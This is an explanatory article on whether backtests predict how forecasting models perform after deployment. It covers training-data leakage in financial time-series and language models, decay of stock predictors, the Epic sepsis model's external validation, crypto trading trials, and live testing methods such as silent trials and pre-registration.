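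Models that forecast numbers are much cheaper to train, so researchers can train a separate version for every year. They can then replace the properly dated version with one trained on later data, keep everything else the same, and measure how the results change. Chen and colleagues did this for financial forecasts.

### When training on the future made forecasts worse

Chen and colleagues used five kinds of forecasting model, three from the Chronos family and two from TimesFM, to forecast the monthly returns of 14 national stock markets, minus the risk-free rate, over the next one, three, six and twelve months. Another team had trained a separate version of each kind for every year, on the daily returns of individual companies.

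For a forecast starting in 2010, the properly dated version is the one trained up to the end of 2009. The researchers compared it with versions trained up to the end of 2010, 2011 and 2012, giving every version the same past returns. They scored each comparison as

100 × (squared error of dated version − squared error of later version) / squared error of the historical average

where the historical average is a simple forecast that returns will match their past average. A positive score means that the later version did better.

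Many of the dated versions clearly beat the historical average, so they were worth comparing with. For the US market, the smallest Chronos model's squared error was 3.45% lower than the historical average's for one-month forecasts and 15.12% lower for six-month forecasts.

Five models and four time horizons give 20 comparisons for each market. When the training data came from US companies only, the later versions did worse in 18 of the 20 US comparisons, and the median score was −5.94. For the other 13 markets, the researchers took the median across markets in each comparison, and the later versions did worse in all 20.

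The loss began as soon as the training data passed the forecast date. In the United States, a version one year older than the dated version did 0.72 points worse on average, while a version one year newer did 5.65 points worse. Each yearly version comes from a separate training run, so some of the differences are random, but random variation should have hurt the older version as much as the newer one. Chen and colleagues suggest that patterns learned from later markets may be less useful for earlier ones, though their comparison cannot isolate the cause.

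The later versions also led to worse investments. The researchers used the one-month forecasts to decide how much to invest in the stock market, then calculated the risk-free return that an investor would value as highly as each strategy. With the later versions, this figure was typically 1.77 percentage points a year lower in the United States and 2.14 points lower elsewhere. It was lower in 56 of the 65 combinations of model and foreign market.

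Adding other countries' companies to the training data changed the pattern. The "factors" in the last row are the returns of standard investment strategies.

| Training data | US market: median score | US: later version better | Other markets: median score | Others: later version better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | −5.94 | 2 of 20 | −5.19 | 0 of 20 |
| Companies worldwide | +1.37 | 12 of 20 | −0.16 | 9 of 20 |
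| Companies worldwide, plus factors | −3.64 | 7 of 20 | +0.35 | 11 of 20 |

Among the properly dated versions, the US-trained one was the most accurate in 16 of the 20 US comparisons, so the positive scores do not mean that global training produced better forecasts. The scores may be positive because a weaker starting point left later versions more room to improve.

A simple calculation shows how extra data can make a forecast worse. Let e be the dated version's error and D the amount by which the later version changes the forecast. The reduction in squared error is

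e² − (e − D)² = 2eD − D²

Suppose the dated forecast is 2 points too low. Raising it by 1 point cuts the squared error by 3, from 4 to 1, while lowering it by 1 point increases the squared error by 5, from 4 to 9. A model that is equally likely to do either adds 1 to the squared error on average, so changes have to be in the right direction often enough to make up for their size. In the US tests, the later versions needed a correlation above 0.137 between their changes and the dated version's errors to break even, but the actual correlation was −0.014.

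### How this fits with studies that found inflated scores

These results seem to conflict with the evidence from language models. In the simulated-ignorance study, models did much better on questions from before their cutoffs, and in the twin-model experiment, adding documents that stated the outcomes improved the forecasts. Chen and colleagues also cite *DatedGPT*, a 2026 paper on dated language models, which found that later training led to higher scores.

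The kind of model probably explains much of the difference. A language model can match a named event and date to a report of what happened. The financial models receive only a list of past returns, and they were trained on companies' daily returns, not the monthly returns of whole markets. They have little opportunity to look up an answer, but training on later data still changes the patterns they apply. Even for language models, the effect is not always positive. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work in which general knowledge about companies offset the advantage of knowing the future.

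Even when a version trained on later data scores lower, the test is invalid, because a backtest is meant to show how a model would have performed at the time. Nobody in January 2010 could have used a model trained on data from 2012. The later version's forecasts can also differ from the dated version's. For one of the TimesFM models, replacing the dated version with the next year's switched the one-month US forecast between a gain and a loss in 27.9% of months. Nor can a developer treat the later version's score as a cautious estimate, because the direction of the bias depends on the training data and is unknown without a dated version to compare. A score that is too low could lead the developer to reject a useful method.

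Even the dated versions are not perfect reconstructions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that although their training data stop at the right date, researchers designed the models much later. A forecaster in 2010 could not have used these models either.

### Why leaving out the target market is not enough

Although the US-trained models had no data from the other 13 markets, replacing the dated version with later ones changed the forecasts for those markets and usually made them worse. A test on Germany or Canada could therefore look like a clean test on an unseen region and still be affected by the version used. Markets share events such as financial crises, so US returns from 2008 contain information about what happened in Germany that year. The experiment cannot separate the effect of shared events from that of other differences between the versions, but in either case a test with a later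 version does not reproduce what a forecaster could have done at the time.

The same applies to harvests when neighbouring countries share a drought. A developer who trains a model from scratch can hold out the region and the period together, but a developer who uses a pretrained model cannot remove anything from its training data. The forecast date then has to come after the training cutoff, even if the training data included nothing from the test country.

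## Do backtest results predict performance after deployment?

Backtests often overstate how well a system will perform later, even when the training data end before the test period begins. In studies that compared backtests with later results, the drop in performance ranged from almost nothing to more than half of a model's advantage over guessing. The ranking of systems also often changed, especially when conditions changed.

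### Stock predictors after their sample ended

The longest record comes from finance. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics that published studies had found to predict share returns, such as a company's size or its recent price rise. For each one, they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares predicted to do best and betting against the fifth predicted to do worst. They followed these returns to 2013.

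| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

McLean and Pontiff (2016) estimated that the returns from stock-market predictors fell by 26% after the sample ended and by 58% after publication, compared with each predictor's average return during the sample. The 26% drop is an upper limit on the effect of selecting lucky results from many trials, because some traders probably read drafts before publication and their trading would account for part of it. The remaining 32 percentage points are therefore a minimum estimate of the effect of publication.

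Returns after publication were lowest for predictors that relied on easily traded shares, as one would expect if investors were acting on the research. Trading in the affected shares also rose. But the predictors still had some value, and some did not weaken at all. Earlier research found that the returns from buying shares that had recently done well rose after the best-known study of that strategy appeared in 1993.

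These predictors had passed peer review, and their samples averaged 27 years. Strategies with less scrutiny and shorter samples can do much worse. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, studied 888 strategies from Quantopian, a website where the public could write and test trading algorithms. Each strategy had at least six months of data from after its backtest. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest accounted for less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.16. The more times a user had backtested a strategy, the further its later results fell short of the backtest, as expected from the earlier calculation about selecting among trials. The volatility of a strategy's backtest returns predicted its later performance better than the level of those returns did.

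### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Backtest results can also differ from later results because the two measure different things. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it.

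In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own materials. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the model's margin over chance was between half and three-fifths smaller than Epic's figures implied.

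Part of this loss came from differences in how Epic and the Michigan team measured performance, rather than from moving the model to new patients. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The timing also differed. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* explains that the Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. A score that rises after a doctor has ordered antibiotics may be correct, but it comes too late to be useful as a warning.

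The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed. Scoring the same Michigan patients under both definitions, with and without the late scores, would show this. The figures do show that the developer's number poorly predicted the model's value as an early warning in this hospital system. The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had since revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

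### When people react to the model

Using a model can change the relationship it learned between inputs and outcomes. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, a sepsis model flags the 100 at highest risk. At first, nobody sees the alerts. Later, doctors see them and treat flagged patients early, which prevents three-quarters of the sepsis cases in that group.

| | Patients | Sepsis cases, alerts hidden | Sepsis cases, alerts shown |
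|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 36 | 36 |

The patients and the model are the same, but only 10% of flagged patients develop sepsis, down from 40%. The share of all cases that the model flags falls from 53% to 22%. By both measures the model seems to have failed, although it has prevented 30 cases. If the hospital then retrains it on the new records, the retrained model will assign these warning signs a risk of only 10%. It may stop flagging such patients, in which case doctors will stop treating them early and their risk will return to 40%.

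Reactions to a model's predictions can also make the model look better than it is. If an alert prompts a doctor to record sepsis in a borderline case, the alert is counted as correct when the model is scored against billing codes.

When many investors buy the shares that a model favours, they push up the price and reduce the profit left for the next buyer. This is the most likely explanation for much of the fall in returns that McLean and Pontiff found after publication. Language models may be having the same effect. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites research in which a language model's reading of headlines predicted the next day's share returns, but less well as more investors used such models. A backtest of a new model cannot include these reactions, because nobody was using the model during the period tested.

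### Breaks with no precedent

The online retailer described earlier changed its customers' behaviour in a different way, by running a promotion far more generous than any before it. A different kind of model would not have solved the problem. Duan and colleagues also tested boosted trees, whose AUROC fell from 0.736 to 0.686, about as much as the neural network's.

No backtest could have included the promotion, but the firm's marketing staff knew it was coming, even if the model's developers did not, because the firm chose its date and terms. Duan and colleagues recommend identifying likely shifts early, simulating data that reflect them, and reporting the worst result as well as the average. Simulating the promotion would have required guessing which customers it would attract and whether they would stay, but it could have shown how wrong the model would be if large discounts were no longer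 a sign that customers were about to leave.

### A new period or a real market?

A live result can differ from a backtest because the world has changed or because the simulation was unrealistic. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, separated the two by running the same trading systems in three stages:

1. They backtested 32 systems on prices from 2025.
2. They ran 14 of the best from each category on a cryptocurrency exchange from June to September 2026, with simulated money but live prices.
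3. They gave four of those systems real money for the last four weeks.

Each system kept the same settings throughout. The table shows the median return for the 14 systems in the second stage.

| Type of system | 2025 backtest | 2026, simulated money | Profitable in 2025 | Profitable in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (8) | 36.0% | −9.8% | 8 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning, language models and agents (6) | −29.9% | 13.2% | 0 | 6 |

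The researchers then ran a backtest on the same months of 2026. Its returns differed from those of the simulated-money trial by 6.25 percentage points on average, and ten of the 14 systems did better in the trial than in the backtest. That error is substantial but much smaller than the change from 2025 to 2026, so most of the reversal came from the new period. Bitcoin had lost 7.6% in 2025 and gained 30.4% during the trial.

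With real money, three of the four systems earned less than in the simulated-money trial over the same weeks. Only one made a profit, of 3.7%, while Bitcoin rose 11.6%. The gap between the intended price and the price the system got was about six times as large as in the simulated trial. Four systems over four weeks are too few to estimate a typical loss, but the simulated trial understated this cost even though it used live prices.

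### Backtested and live AI forecasts

For language models, leakage can also make backtest results differ from live results. In *FinForesight*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much closer the two become as leakage controls get stricter. They used three language models in a research system that searches the web to forecast outcomes for US companies over matched one-week periods. The backtest questions dated from after the models' training cutoffs, and the live questions did not yet have answers when the forecasts were made.

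The researchers first let the models search freely, then blocked pages published after the forecast date. In the strictest version, another language model also removed any text that contained later information or had an uncertain date. Across three tasks and three models, the average difference between backtest and live scores fell from 0.120 to 0.062 and then to 0.029, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1.

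| Task and test | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price direction after an event:** free search | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Strictest backtest | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Live | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| **Company results:** free search | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Strictest backtest | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Live | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| **Ranking shares by return:** free search | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
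| Strictest backtest | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Live | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Strict search controls do not help if the questions date from before the training cutoffs. For the same tasks, US scores on such questions were on average 0.116 higher than the live scores, an error about as large as the one unrestricted search produced.

The close match in the strictest backtest is encouraging, but it covers only one country and one short period. Part of the match could also be due to luck or overcorrection. The filter rejects doubtful pages, so it may remove evidence that a forecaster could legitimately have used and lower the backtest score too much. The live scores for price direction are also surprisingly high, because share prices are hard to predict. Under the published formula, they correspond to Brier scores of 0.08 to 0.10, where lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

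Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, found a larger discrepancy when they repeated live searches after the event. In September 2026, they saved the results that four commercial search services returned for open questions on two prediction markets. After 60 of the questions had settled, they reran the searches, limited to pages from before the forecast date where the service allowed it. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 with the saved results from one service and 0.137 with the later results from the same service. With the later results from another service, it scored 0.080. Both later scores would have put it well ahead of the market prices, which scored 0.176 on the full set of 144 settled questions. With the evidence saved at the time, every model they tested was less accurate than the market.

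### Do rankings hold up better than scores?

A defender of backtesting could reply that it is meant to rank systems or rule out bad ones, not to forecast a score. Rankings should last longer than scores, because if next year's data is harder for every system by the same amount, all the scores fall but their order stays the same.

Luck can still change the order. Suppose each system's score is the sum of the period's difficulty, the system's lasting skill, and luck that is independent from one period to the next. If skill has a standard deviation of s across systems and luck has one of u, the correlation between backtest and live scores is

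s² / (s² + u²)

With s = 8 points and u = 4, the correlation is 0.8. With s = 2 and u = 4, it is only 0.2, so we should expect a system that beat the average by 10 points in the backtest to beat it by only 2 later. A backtest is therefore less useful for choosing among close competitors, which developers often need to do, than for separating very different systems.

The evidence on rankings is mixed:

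| Comparison | Did the order last? |
|---|---|
| 888 Quantopian strategies | Hardly: correlation below 0.16 |
| 14 crypto systems, 2025 backtest and 2026 trial | No: rank correlation of −0.48 |
| The same 14 systems, backtest and trial in the same months | Yes: rank correlation of 0.96 |
| Three language models, strictest backtest and live | Yes on two tasks, no on the third |

The crypto correlations come from ranking the returns that Yu and colleagues report. The contrast between them suggests a backtest can rank systems well for the conditions it covers but mislead about the next period. The negative correlation mostly reflects the reversal between the two groups of systems, since the correlation among the eight machine-learning systems alone was about zero. The researchers had also kept only the best systems in each group, so the remaining systems differed less in skill and were harder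 to rank.

In Liu and colleagues' data, the ranking of models at predicting price direction depended on the backtest's controls against leakage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with unrestricted search, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came first both in the strictest backtest and live, because leakage had helped some models more than others. For company results, all three versions of the backtest ranked the models in the same order as the live test. For ranking shares, the model that did best live came last in every version. But a random ranking would score about 0.42 on that task, and the live scores were only 0.42 to 0.45, so the models showed hardly any skill to compare.

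In other tests, backtest rankings were more reliable. In the FinCAD study described earlier, the ranking of language models on old trading data predicted their ranking in 2025 well, even without a correction for memory. At the retailer, the boosted trees performed slightly better than the neural network both before and after the promotion, although both models got worse.

Backtests are also an imperfect way to rule out bad systems. A firm that rejected every crypto system that lost money in 2025 would have discarded six that made money in 2026 and kept six that lost money that year. Making a profit is easier in a rising market, and only three of the 14 systems did better than holding Bitcoin, but the firm would have rejected two of those three.

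A failure is more informative when the developer knows why it happened. The weather model trained without strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms, and it probably won't do better next year. But a poor return over a single year may just mean that the year did not suit the strategy.

### Silent trials and pre-registered forecasts

Two kinds of live test avoid some of these problems. In a pre-registered forecast, the developer records the prediction, the model version and the scoring rule before anyone knows the outcome. In a silent trial, the model runs on live data in the place where people will use it, but nobody sees or acts on its output. The simulated-money stage of the crypto study was in effect a silent trial.

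| Test | What it adds to a backtest | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registered forecasts | No leaked outcomes, and no choosing the best result afterwards | Missing or late data in daily use, unless the forecasts use the live system |
| Silent trial | Real inputs, delays and recording practices | How people react to the output |
| Trial with random use | The effect of using the model | Rare events and later changes |

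All three take time. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) notes that a live trading day happens only once, whereas a developer can rerun a backtest for each new system. Short live tests can also mislead. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a test in which only one of nine models made money over 24 trading days, but the US market fell 6.9% in that period, so the test shows little about how the models would do in a normal month.

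Small samples are another problem. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) mentions a live evaluation that found no significant difference between a group of language models and a human crowd on 31 questions. If the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 from question to question (an invented but plausible figure), 31 questions give a standard error of 0.027. Only a difference of about 0.05 or more would then be statistically significant, which is larger than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four main models in *ForecastGym*.

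Pre-registration would help in evaluating Jajal and colleagues' own system, which predicts whether announced company mergers will go through. In a backtest on 404 large deals from 2025, its Brier score, weighted to give completed and failed deals equal importance, was 0.151, compared with 0.199 for probabilities inferred from share prices. They took unusual care to prevent leakage, excluding the open web and using only models with training cutoffs before the test period. On the strength of these results, they gave the system to analysts and portfolio managers as a decision aid. Recording its forecasts for new deals from that day on would take little effort, but the outcomes would arrive slowly, because the median US deal takes 175 days to close.

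A live test can be reused if the evidence is saved along with the forecasts. Tao and colleagues save what each search service returns every two days, then let any model released before the questions opened forecast from the same pages. As in any live test, both the model and the evidence predate the outcomes. But the saved pages cover only the searches the researchers ran, so testing an agent that would search differently requires a new recording. The choice of search service also changed one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst of the four models.

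How well a backtest predicts performance after deployment also depends on the questions it uses. Paleka and colleagues warn that forecasting sites favour topics that competitive forecasters find interesting. Even if a test on such questions handles timing perfectly, it may be a poor guide for a company that wants forecasts about its suppliers.

Neither a silent trial nor a pre-registered forecast shows what happens once people act on the model. To measure that, a hospital could show the alerts for a random half of flagged patients and hide them for the other half. In the invented example, about 40% of flagged patients would develop sepsis where the alerts were hidden and 10% where doctors saw them. The 40% measures the model's accuracy when doctors don't act on its alerts, and the difference of about 30 percentage points measures the benefit of the alerts. Hiding alerts is hard to justify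 once doctors know the alerts help, so the best time for such a trial is before the hospital adopts the model everywhere.
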